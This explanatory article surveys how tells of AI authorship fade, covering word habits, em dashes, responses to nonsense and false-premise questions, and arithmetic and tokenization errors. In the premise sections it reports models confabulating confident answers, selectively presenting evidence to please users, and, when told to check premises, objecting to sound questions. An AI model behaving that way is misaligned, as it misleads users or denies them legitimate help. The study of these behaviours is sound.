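# How long behavioral tells of machine origin persist as AI models improve

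## What counts as a tell, and how one disappears

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models. Since ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, people have used chatbots to draft essays, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, often without disclosing it. Readers who wanted to know whether a person or a program had written something began to collect giveaways, such as arithmetic mistakes, overused verbs and apologies no human would write. These giveaways are now called "tells", the card players' word for a mannerism that reveals a player's hand.

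A tell is a feature of a text or conversation that machines produce more often than people do, which makes it evidence of machine origin. People also write "delve" and get sums wrong, so a tell rarely proves anything by itself. A tell can disappear without any change in the machines if enough people pick up the habit.

"Machine origin" is a loose term, because many people write a draft themselves and have a model polish it. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) compared text from eight models across five kinds of writing. A small set of features, mostly measures of how varied and predictable the wording is, separated generated text from human text throughout. Edited text did not carry the same traces, and the features were much worse at separating it from human text. A tell found in generated text may therefore be absent from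 text that a model only revised.

### Errors, habits and self-identification

Some tells are errors of ability. A model gets a digit wrong when adding two long numbers, or miscounts the letters in a short word, where a careful adult would not. Others are habits from training that aren't errors. "Delve" is an ordinary verb that became suspicious only because models used it so much more than people did. Sometimes the text includes an explicit statement of its source, such as "as an AI language model", that somebody pasted without reading.

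Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a field guide by volunteer editors to undisclosed chatbot text, lists that phrase as a historical indicator. Alongside it, the guide lists notices about a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. The kinds can overlap in a cutoff notice, which identifies the writer as a machine but also reports a real limit, since early chatbots could not look up recent events.

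Developers may want models to keep identifying themselves as AI. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by thezvi, quotes a rule to "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know" from the "constitution" Anthropic publishes to describe how it intends Claude to behave. So a model can stop announcing that it is an AI in text that people paste elsewhere and still answer honestly when asked directly.

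### How developers make a model, and where habits enter

Most companies keep their training methods private, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage for one family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. The larger model first learned from about 5.5 trillion tokens of raw text (a token is a word or part of one). A shorter stage of 100 billion tokens concentrated on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and another taught the model to handle long documents. Together, these stages took about 47 days and produced a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, such as the first half of a news story.

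Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The Olmo team spent about nine days on it, training the model first on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was better than the other, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that score well. A company selling a chatbot then adds components outside the model, such as standing instructions that users usually don't see and tools like web search or a calculator.

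Much of the recognisable chatbot style seems to enter during post-training. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, gave base models and their post-trained versions the same human-written openings and compared continuations of similar length. Of the several detectors they used to estimate whether a machine wrote each text, the strongest, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations and only 9.2% of the base ones. Commercial detectors probably learn mostly from chatbot output, so part of that gap may reflect how Pangram was trained. But a measure that used no detector gave a similar result. In all five kinds of writing, post-trained text shared shorter runs of words with a large collection of pre-2023 text than base text did.

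Base models have quirks too. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human writing on 24 features, and every model, including the base models, diverged on at least 15. Post-training does not always amplify a habit. In a small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the post-trained version produced none in about 9,000. Four dashes are weak evidence, but most readers would have expected an increase after post-training.

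The rewards used in post-training are a suspected source of tells. The researchers Tom Juzek and Zina Ward suggest that reinforcement learning may lead models to overuse certain words, according to the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters*. A reward also caused some of OpenAI's models to habitually mention goblins.

### Four ways a tell can go

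Errors that come from a lack of ability disappear as models get better at the task. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Ettinger and colleagues report 49.2% for OLMo 2 32B and 96.2% for Olmo 3.1 32B Think, a successor that writes out its reasoning before answering. On a 2024 exam from AIME, an American contest for strong school students, the score rose from 4.6% to 80.6%. Few adults could do that well unaided, so this kind of tell can reverse, and past some level a right answer looks more mechanical than a wrong one. Greater ability does much less to change a habit such as using dashes, because there is no correct number of them for a better model to converge on.

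Developers can also try to remove a tell directly by changing the training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that training examples mentioning a date cutoff were associated with invented cutoff dates and with replies opening "As an AI language model...", so the developers filtered those examples out for two sizes of the model. But Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that training Claude to show even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects, so fixing one habit may well introduce another.

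An added instruction or tool can hide a tell without removing its cause. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that models can imitate a target style convincingly, given the right model, prompt and settings. Training and instruction sometimes work together. Brewster (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to suppress em dashes on request. Tools matter more for tells that come from missing information. Wikipedia's editors now consider a lack of sources a weak sign of AI writing, partly because chatbots can search the web and often supply citations, though these may be wrong. The old behaviour may return if the user switches off the search tool or drops the instruction.

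Finally, users can edit a tell out, or ask the model to. Geng and Trotta's *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) tracked words in the abstracts of scientific preprints. "Delve" and "intricate" began to decline soon after researchers publicly named them as ChatGPT favourites in March and April 2024, while some less notorious words kept rising. However, in the experiment behind *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised model-written drafts to match their own style, and the results moved towards that style but stayed closer to machine text than to what they wrote unaided.

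Published text alone rarely shows in which of these ways a tell disappeared. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, examined 14,262 papers from a large conference on human-computer interaction. They found that marker words, meaning words whose frequency rose sharply in texts written with language models, spiked around 2024 and then faded. That pattern would fit equally well if newer models use the words less or if authors strike them out. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) covers 1.8 million articles, but its data cannot separate changed tools from changed habits of use. The cleaner test is to run the models and examine their default output, which is what a model writes when nobody has asked for a particular style or persona.

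### How strong a tell is

The strength of a tell is a likelihood ratio:

P(feature | machine) / P(feature | human)

A feature's likelihood ratio is the share of machine texts that have it divided by the share of human texts that have it. If a phrase appears in 20% of machine texts and 2% of human texts, the ratio is 10, so finding the phrase in a text multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 10. If half of all texts come from machines, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only 5% do, the odds rise from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%, so roughly two out of three texts with the phrase are human.

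Now let the machines change while people go on writing as before:

| Machine texts with the feature | Human texts with the feature | Ratio | A 50% prior becomes | A 5% prior becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 10 | 91% | 34% |
| 5% | 2% | 2.5 | 71% | 12% |
| 2% | 2% | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.5 | 33% | 3% |

At 2% the feature carries no information, although machines still produce it. Below 2% it becomes weak evidence of a human writer. Something like this has happened to the em dash. Gruber (2026) quotes a study by The Economist in which ChatGPT used markedly fewer dashes than any other writer tested, including people.

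The absence of a tell is much weaker evidence than its presence. In the original example, 80% of machine texts and 98% of human texts lack the phrase, a ratio of about 0.82, so not finding it lowers a 50% prior only to 45%. Several tells together can be stronger evidence than one. Two features with a ratio of 10 each would raise the 5% prior to 84% if they occurred independently within each group of texts, though real features seldom do. Wikipedia's editors treat one or two overused words as possible coincidence, but a heavy concentration of them as one of the strongest signs of machine origin.

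The human rate is harder to pin down than the machine rate. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) ranks words by how much more common they are in machine text than in human text. "Additionally" tops the English list, with 421 uses in the machine sample and none in the human one. People do write "additionally", and a sample from lawyers or undergraduates would have included some uses. Miranda (2026) makes the same point about punctuation in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already Use It*: a dash is no evidence of machine origin if the writer always used dashes. The human rate can also change over time. Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, discusses reports that some writers now avoid words associated with AI. If many do, the human rate falls and the ratio rises again.

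Marker words have become a weaker sign of machine assistance in astronomy papers. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) estimates that the excess of these words in assisted papers fell from 3.5 times the background rate in early 2023 to 1.5 times by 2026. If those figures are treated, roughly, as likelihood ratios, they would raise a 50% prior probability of assistance to 78% in early 2023 and to 60% by 2026. Assistance also became much more common over this period, so a reader in 2026 would have good reason to suspect it in any given astronomy paper before reading it.

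### Dating a disappearance

A tell's lifetime runs from its first public description to its disappearance from the default output of leading models, as measured by a stated test. The first fix is a separate date, when a model stops failing on the particular examples people had shared.

These can be years apart. A developer can train a model on a notorious question, or add an instruction about it, without improving its answers to reworded versions. Removing a habit may take a new round of post-training, and users may not get the fix until the next release. A tell can also fade from one developer's models while becoming more common in another's. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave the same prompts about climate, health misinformation and mathematics anxiety to models from 2024 and 2026. Safety disclaimers at the start of an answer had almost disappeared from OpenAI's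 GPT-5.4 Mini, at 0.2% of texts, but had increased in Anthropic's models, reaching 46% in Claude Haiku 4.5. Both are small, cheap models, so the figures may not hold for the companies' best ones, but anyone who tested only one company's models would have badly misjudged when the disclaimers disappeared.

Tells take even longer to disappear from the text that readers encounter. Wikipedia's editors note that em dashes still turn up because many people do not use the latest models. In the engineering articles, marker words peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 words in June 2025, more than a year after researchers had publicly identified "delve" as a marker, and were still at 51.5 that December. Tests of the models are also infrequent, so even careful dating can only place a tell's disappearance between the last test that found it in a leading model and the first that found it in none.

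## Nonsense questions and false premises

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker got early access to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and tested how close it came to passing a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a conversation whether the other party is a person or a machine. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* reports that ordinary questions did little to give it away. GPT-3 correctly answered how many legs a frog has, who was president in 1801 and which highway to take from Oakland to North Lake Tahoe. It was wrong about whether a toaster is heavier than a pencil, and Lacker guessed that no web page compares the two. So he moved on to questions that nobody would ask.

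When Lacker asked GPT-3 nonsense questions, it answered that a foot has two eyes, and that the sun and a blade of grass have one each. It also answered that you sporgle a morgle by using a sporgle, that a quoit has three bonks, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker then asked whether it understood the questions, and it answered yes. He recommended nonsense questions to anyone judging a Turing test.

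All of these questions have a false premise, meaning they take for granted something untrue or meaningless. The replies are confabulations, which are made-up answers stated fluently and confidently. They weren't random, though. GPT-3 named William Penn as president of the United States in 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I as president in 1600. The United States didn't exist in either year, but both people held or claimed power over some part of what later became the country, and Lacker thought the answers were good guesses in a way.

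This was one of the strongest tells. An adult might joke about bonks, but very few would seriously answer with a number.

### Why GPT-3 played along

GPT-3 was a base model, so it only continued text. Lacker's prompt opened with OpenAI's suggested default of five sensible questions, on matters like life expectancy and the World Series, each followed by a short, direct answer. After that opening, the most likely continuation of a sixth question is another short, direct answer, almost regardless of the question. People seldom put meaningless questions into lists of trivia, so the training text probably contained few examples of anyone objecting to one. Each reply also became part of the text that GPT-3 had to continue, so once the transcript contained an answer about the eyes of a foot, an answer about the eyes of the sun fitted the pattern.

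Nick Cammarata of OpenAI gave much the same diagnosis. In a reply to Lacker quoted in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, he wrote that GPT-3 is "not trying to be right"; it completes the text with whatever the AI in the conversation would probably say. He therefore changed the character by adding an introduction describing "a brilliant AI" that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, plus two examples of nonsense questions. With this prompt, GPT-3 output "yo be real" in response to the question about bonks, but the probabilities were fairly close. The model gave "yo" a 36% probability as the first token, against 17.5% for "A", which would have led to the answer that a quoit has two bonks.

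*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* then describes a larger trial, with more examples in the prompt and 51 questions that its author classed as sensible or not. GPT-3 rejected 14 of the 15 nonsense questions, including several made entirely of real words, such as how much red weighs. It missed only the question of how to calculate the volume of a square, a mistake people also make. After one repair to the prompt, it accepted 29 of the 36 sensible questions. Nobody could know the answers to five of the seven it wrongly rejected, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on the day she met Julius Caesar.

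At least some of the time, GPT-3 seems to have matched the wording of the nonsense examples in its prompt rather than what was wrong with them. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both of the prompt's examples beginning with "how" were nonsense. Adding two sensible "how" questions to the prompt fixed that. But the prompt also contained the nonsense question about rainbows and Hawaii, and GPT-3 then rejected the sensible question of why Hawaii has so many rainbows. It also rejected "Where do I learn to play piano?" after an example about rocks learning the piano.

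### Meaningless or merely unusual?

The argument resumed in June 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published in The Economist some questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 gave a date in October 2016. They asked how many pieces of sound there are in a typical cumulonimbus cloud, and it gave a number. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 didn't understand what it was saying and was unaware that it didn't.

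LessWrong user rictic responded with a shorter version of Cammarata's trick, an instruction to say "yo be real" if a question was nonsense, and reported that GPT-3 could then often tell nonsense questions from sensible ones. If that was right, Hofstadter had shown only that GPT-3 answers nonsense when nothing in the prompt suggests doing otherwise, and it might still be able to recognise nonsense.

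Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected instead that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and that it would reject sensible questions if they were odd enough. He also thought rictic's prompt was flawed because people say things like "be real" to questions they couldn't possibly answer, not just to meaningless ones. So his own prompt told GPT-3 to give the answer if it knew it, say "I don't know" if the question was meaningful but it didn't know the answer, and say "yo be real" if the question was pure nonsense. The prompt then gave one example of each.

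GPT-3 responded "yo be real" when Davis asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system (there are not, since there are nine muses and eight planets) and whether any Dutch landscape painting is within a mile of a hot dog stand. It responded "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven other questions, five of them correctly. Davis judged that GPT-3 sorted the three kinds of question better than chance but not reliably, and he warned that his sample of about 25 questions was very small. Other people who tried similar prompts got noticeably better or worse answers depending on the settings, so his test doesn't show how good GPT-3 was at its best.

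His suspicion fits the earlier trouble with rainbows and pianos. A more general reason not to read too much into "yo be real" is that warning a model about nonsense makes it far easier to spot. Suppose one question in 10,000 in ordinary text is nonsense. A reader who starts from that rate needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 to become 80% confident that a particular question is nonsense. If the instructions warn of nonsense and the reader starts from one in three, a likelihood ratio of 8 is enough. Crude cues could supply that much, such as an invented word, or "square root" in the same sentence as "banana". Getting from one in 10,000 to 80% probably takes some grasp of what countries and bridges are. Success with a prompt that warns of nonsense is therefore weak evidence that the model could have recognised it unaided.

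GPT-3's default behaviour was what mattered for detecting machines, because most people who used it in 2022 did not write prompts to help it handle nonsense questions. However, a judge can't assume that the other side hasn't added such a prompt.

### Did OpenAI patch the examples by hand?

People disagreed about why answers improved. In January 2022, the economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. The answers included a yes, a no and a question about whether he had a TV. When he tried again in March, GPT-3 twice gave the same sensible advice against it. Other bad answers that had been published had improved too. Smith read that OpenAI had used about 40 contractors to label data, and suspected they were correcting embarrassing answers by hand as critics published them.

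His best evidence was a change in one of GPT-3's answers. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 replied that it depended on the situation. The next day it recommended the match. It still gave an evasive reply when he asked about a box or a match, as one would expect if somebody had written a correction only for the original wording.

Random sampling and post-training turned out to explain the changes in GPT-3's answers better than human editing did. GPT-3 picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers a minute apart. When someone asked it the campfire question several times in a row, some replies recommended a match and one said that either would do. The contractors were real, but their job had been to write and rank example answers for a round of post-training, which could easily have produced the improvements Smith saw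 between January and March. OpenAI told the reporter Katyanna Quach that it did not hire copywriters to edit generated answers, and Smith accepted that he had been mistaken.

Even without hand-editing, a published question and its correct answer can end up in the next model's training text, which casts some doubt on the best-known fix. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, users tried Hofstadter and Bender's questions on it and reported that it handled them correctly, with no mention of "yo be real". By then the questions had been in print for almost six months. But ChatGPT had also been post-trained as an assistant, which would have made it much more likely than GPT-3 to object to a silly question. Lacker's kind of nonsense had been a dependable tell for a little over two years, and it stopped working roughly as the blogger Scott Alexander had forecast for failures of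 this sort.

### Nonsense in technical language

A question can be meaningless without containing invented words. BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev, consists of questions that combine real professional terms in ways that make no sense. One concerns the "fiduciary intensity" of the sections of a board resolution. Directors have fiduciary duties, which oblige them to act in the company's interest, but lawyers have no measure called fiduciary intensity.

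According to Arena's account, the second version of the test has 100 questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics, written using 13 techniques for producing nonsense. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every reply. A reply counts as clear pushback if it identifies the question as incoherent and declines to go along with it, as partial recognition if it raises some problem but still works with the premise, and as accepted nonsense if it treats the question as valid. People usually quote the clear pushback rate, which is the share of questions that a model openly rejects as nonsense.

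When Arena published its results, that rate ran from 2% to 91% across 88 combinations of model and setting. A copy of the project's leaderboard from September 2026 adds newer models:

| Developer | Arena's results, older models first | September 2026 leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 12%, GPT-5.4 48% | GPT-6 Astra 69% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 15%, Gemini 3 Pro 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% | |
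| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 91% | Claude Opus 4.8 95%, Opus 5 73%, Opus 5.5 63% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 78% | Qwen3.8 Max 95% or 27%, depending on its reasoning setting |

GPT-4o, released in 2024, clearly rejected only about one in eight of these questions, even though ChatGPT had learned to handle the question about Egypt and the Golden Gate Bridge well before then. So the tell persisted, but in subjects where most judges couldn't use it. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted nonsense at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Then Claude Sonnet, followed by Claude Opus, began to push back on more than 70% of the questions, and later on more than 90%.

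Arena says that OpenAI's and Google's models had not improved much across generations. That seems to understate OpenAI's progress, since its rate had quadrupled, but the improvement was neither steady nor general. In May 2026 Gostev, posting as petergpt in the *BullshitBench v2* changelog, added a chat version of GPT-5.5. It clearly pushed back on 34 questions, partially challenged 39 and accepted the remaining 27 outright. Its clear pushback rate was lower than the one Arena had reported for GPT-5.4, though the two models may have run with different settings.

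The September figures for Anthropic are stranger. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 95% of the questions, and two later models, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, did much worse. With only 100 questions, the ten-point difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 could be chance. The 22-point fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is very unlikely to be chance, because it is over four times its standard error if the questions are treated as independent draws. The questions are public, but leakage can't explain the fall, since a model that had seen them in training would presumably score higher.

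Anthropic's newer models probably respond differently because of something in post-training, not because they are less able to understand the questions. A model that can follow a harder argument in finance or physics should find it easier to see that a term means nothing. Other models' scores also suggest that ability is only part of the explanation. Arena found that larger models tend to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), scored 13%, and Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion, scored 78%. Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that size or extra reasoning won't produce the skill by itself.

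Reasoning often made things worse. Many recent models can write out a long chain of working before they reply, and users or developers can turn this up, down or off. Arena found that for several model families, the rate of clear pushback dropped when reasoning was on. A plausible explanation, which Arena offers only as a possibility, is that training in reasoning rewards a model for solving whatever problem it gets, so the model spends the extra effort building an answer rather than checking whether the question makes sense. Qwen3.8 Max's rate was 95% at one setting, tying with the best model on the September list, and 27% at another, below Claude Opus 4.1. Anyone dating the end of this tell would therefore get a different answer depending on which setting they took to be the default.

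### Noticing nonsense and saying so

A model might score low on BullshitBench because it did not recognise the nonsense, or because it recognised it and answered anyway. *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* argues that the benchmark can't separate the two, and that its scores partly measure how blunt a model is.

The critique examined 8,000 published replies and the instructions to the judges, which give zero to a reply that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers, unless it also challenges the specific incoherence. All three judges gave zero to Gemini 2.0 Flash's reply about fiduciary intensity, which began by stating that this "is not a standard legal term" but then defined the term and built a scoring system around it.

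A search for explicit phrases such as "not a real concept" found them in 194 of 3,242 failing replies, or 6%. A looser search that included words like "metaphor" and "analogy" raised the share to about 25%, but those words appeared more often in failing replies than in successful ones, so they are poor evidence that a model had detected a problem with the question. The critique itself treats 6% as the defensible figure.

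That is not enough to explain the low scores. On the benchmark's scale, where clear pushback earns 2 points and partial recognition 1, Anthropic's models averaged 1.35 and OpenAI's 0.77. If all 194 of those replies got partial credit, the averages would rise to 1.36 and 0.78. Phrase-matching can miss recognition that is worded differently, and it cannot detect recognition that a model leaves out of its reply. But the effect behind the bluntness objection would have to be much larger than anyone has measured to explain the gap between developers.

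In 25 comparisons of the same model at different reasoning levels, more reasoning helped in 8, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in 6. Reply length is probably one of several causes, because the judges must decide whether the answer dominates the pushback, which tends to count against long replies. Claude's replies got shorter with reasoning, by 47 characters on average, while replies from other models grew by 155. Scores tended to fall where replies grew longer, though the correlation was modest (-0.38).

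The critique's main example is harder to accept. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro's reply to a nonsensical legal question began by saying that there was "zero attributable elasticity" and got full marks. With reasoning on, its reply called the same question "magnificent", offered to combine several theories into an answer, and got zero. The critique treats the second reply as evidence of deeper understanding, but it could equally show that longer reasoning led the model to accept the premise.

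The grading also has weaknesses. The three judges disagreed in some way on 30% of replies, and Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.664, just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally want before drawing even tentative conclusions. The GPT judge graded OpenAI's models more favorably than the other two judges did. These problems are too small to account for the gap between 91% and 48%, but they are a reason to ignore differences of a few points.

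Training a model on large numbers of exchanges with Claude does not necessarily give it Claude's habit of pushing back. Anthropic has said that the developers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek trained models this way, but their models averaged 0.65, almost the same as models with no known connection to Claude (0.66).

The critique's main complaint matters less for detecting machines than for comparing their abilities. A judge in a conversation sees only the reply. If a model recognises that a question is meaningless but writes three pages of advice on it anyway, the advice still reveals that it is a machine. The critique concedes a similar point about safety: when a user asks about an invented medical concept and gets a treatment plan, it doesn't help the user that the model had spotted the problem.

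### Premises that are false but make sense

Most bad questions in everyday use make sense but assume something false, as when somebody asks why a drug cures a disease that it doesn't cure. A model has to know the facts to reject them, and several studies from 2026 suggest that models have improved least on these questions.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into queries with five levels of presupposition. The mildest asks about the claim, stronger ones express a tentative belief in it or assume that evidence for it exists, and the strongest demands an article that supports it with citations. They gave the queries to six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used another model to judge whether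 each reply agreed with the claim. Its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators well on a sample of 397 replies.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 points, and models using it still failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. The wording mattered a great deal. At the most demanding level, reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims, depending on the model. They also gave fewer neutral replies than the same models without reasoning, so their wrong answers tended to be firmer. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 failures in two of the models and found expressions of uncertainty in the written reasoning in 57% of them. In 43%, the model presented the evidence selectively or misrepresented it. These failures look more like attempts to give the user what the request seemed to want than like ignorance. The tests date from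 December 2025 and left out the strongest models available then, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

Telling a model to check a question's premise can make it contest more false premises, but it can also make it contest sound questions. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested this with 120 false-premise questions and 120 sound ones from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. By default, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, explicitly contested none of the false premises. When the prompt told it to point out false assumptions, it contested 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. For example, it objected that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B did even worse under the same instruction, contesting 76% of the false premises and 78% of the sound questions.

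These results support Davis's objection to "yo be real" from four years earlier, with better numbers. The instruction made the models more willing to object, but barely better at telling false premises from valid ones. How bad this would be in practice depends on how common false premises are. If 13% of questions had one, Llama would correctly contest about 10% of all questions (0.13 × 74%) and wrongly contest about 50% (0.87 × 57%), so roughly five in every six of its objections would be to valid questions.

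The models' internal activity carried some information about which premises were false, but their answers didn't reflect it. Wagner trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to separate false-premise questions from sound ones. He scored it by how often it ranked a false-premise question as more suspect than a sound one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The probes scored 0.69 to 0.73 across five small models. The confidence of the models' wording scored only 0.50 to 0.58, so they sounded about as sure when answering bad questions as good ones. Wagner then used the probe to choose which questions came with an instruction to check premises. Llama now contested 42% of false premises and 14% of sound questions, a much better tradeoff, though it still missed more than half of the false premises. The models had 2 to 14 billion parameters, and Wagner does not assume that much larger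 ones behave the same way.

The 13% comes from Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, who labelled 100 questions from real conversations with chatbots. They compared many methods for catching false premises on four benchmarks, and scored each method both on questions with a false premise and on sound ones. Almost everywhere, the methods that did better on the first kind did worse on the second. To see what that would mean for ordinary use, they weighted the two scores by how common each kind of question is:

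expected score = 0.13 × (score on false premises) + 0.87 × (score on sound questions)

Scores run from 1 to 5. A method that raised the score on false premises from 2 to 4 would add only 0.26 to the total, and a drop of 0.3 points on sound questions would cancel that gain. Simply asking the model the question gave the highest total of any method, and asking it to look for false premises first gave the lowest.

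Wang and colleagues trace the damage to the fact-checking step. They gave models individual premises and asked whether each was true. On questions about cancer, Gemini 3 Flash correctly rejected 93 of 100 false premises but upheld only 38 of 116 true ones. A model that rejects most premises will score well on a test that contains only false ones. The same worry applies to BullshitBench, where every question is nonsense and a model that objected to everything would score 100%. Web search can help. On a set of simpler factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash with search rejected 94% of the false premises, though it still accepted only 76% of the true ones.

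A developer who knows this might reasonably make a model object less, because far more people ask sensible questions than nonsense ones, and they don't like being corrected when they're right. That may be part of why Anthropic's newer models push back less than Opus 4.8 did, though nothing published shows this.

### Would people do better?

Lacker's questions certainly showed a gap between people and machines, which made the tell useful. That gap seems to have closed with ChatGPT, although the evidence is a set of shared examples, not a measured test. Leading models still miss some nonsense phrased in technical language. On the September leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra failed to clearly reject 31% of the questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 37%. The leaderboard predates the models released that November.

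Those failures are still a tell only if people would answer the same questions differently, and Arena's results cover only models. A company lawyer would probably dismiss the term "fiduciary intensity" at once. Someone without legal training couldn't know that the term is empty and might bluff, but many would just say they had no idea, which chatbots seldom do. Most people would also write less than the models did. In the replies that the methodology critique examined, models with no known link to Claude averaged almost 3,900 characters.

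People have much less of an advantage over models when a false premise is plausible. People wrote all the questions in the Reddit collection that Wagner used, and about a quarter of those questions rest on a false premise. People also miss premises they know to be false. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists have studied this "Moses illusion" since the early 1980s. A judge therefore can't conclude much when someone goes along with a false premise in conversation, because people and models both do this.

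Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the nonsense questions in software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Hardly anyone knows enough about all five subjects to do that, so a judge could learn more from seeing nonsense rejected across these subjects than from seeing it accepted.

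## Arithmetic slips and miscounted letters

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, the origin of all later Turing tests. He considered the claim that an interrogator could identify the machine just by setting arithmetic problems, because its "deadly accuracy" would give it away. Turing answered that a machine built for the game would get some answers wrong on purpose. In an example from his sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for 34957 plus 70764 and, about 30 seconds later, gets the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

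The sum of 34957 and 70764 is 105721. In the hundreds column, 9, 7 and a carried 1 make 17, so anyone who forgets the carried 1 gets 16 there and 105621 overall. Early language models also dropped carries, without being instructed to, so for several years a wrong sum was stronger evidence of a machine than a correct one.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, gives the model's accuracy on 2,000 random problems of each kind. GPT-3 did much better when the prompt began with solved examples. These are the paper's figures as *A survey on GPT-3* (2022) reprints them, rounded:

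| Problem | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 77% | 100% |
| Three-digit addition | 34% | 80% |
| Four-digit addition | 4% | 26% |
| Five-digit addition | under 1% | 9% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 20% | 29% |

Turing's question was a five-digit sum, so GPT-3 would have had less than a one in ten chance of getting it right. Most adults with a pencil would manage it. When GPT-3 failed, it gave a definite number straight away, whereas someone who can't add two large numbers in their head usually says so or asks for a minute.

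OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test and found only 17, so the model hadn't simply memorised its sums. Many of its wrong answers left out a carried 1, as one would expect if it was calculating and made a mistake. However, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a research survey, notes that GPT-3 did poorly on large numbers in general but could handle ones that appear often in text, such as those in 12345678 + 87654321.

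Short sums stopped being useful to a judge within about four years. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested the base versions of four open models from 2024, which got between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right. Long sums and multiplication stayed difficult for longer.

### Tokens, carries and missing working

Before a model receives text, software called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which can contain several digits. GPT-3's tokenizer cut numbers according to which strings were common in ordinary text. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that a tokenizer like this may have a single token for 710 and none for 711, so two numbers of the same length could be split differently.

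GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a tidier rule, with groups of three digits starting from the left, and this caused a different problem. Singh and Strouse's example is 8302080 + 3529456. Commas force the tokenizer to group the digits from the right instead:

| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830 · 208 · 0 | 8 · 302 · 080 |
| Second number | 352 · 945 · 6 | 3 · 529 · 456 |
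| Sum | 118 · 315 · 36 | 11 · 831 · 536 |

When the digits are grouped from the right, each group in the answer is the sum of the two groups above it: 080 + 456 is 536, 302 + 529 is 831, and 8 + 3 is 11. Grouping from the left breaks this alignment. To produce 315, the model has to combine the last digit of each number's first group with the first two digits of its second group, then add the carry from the next column.

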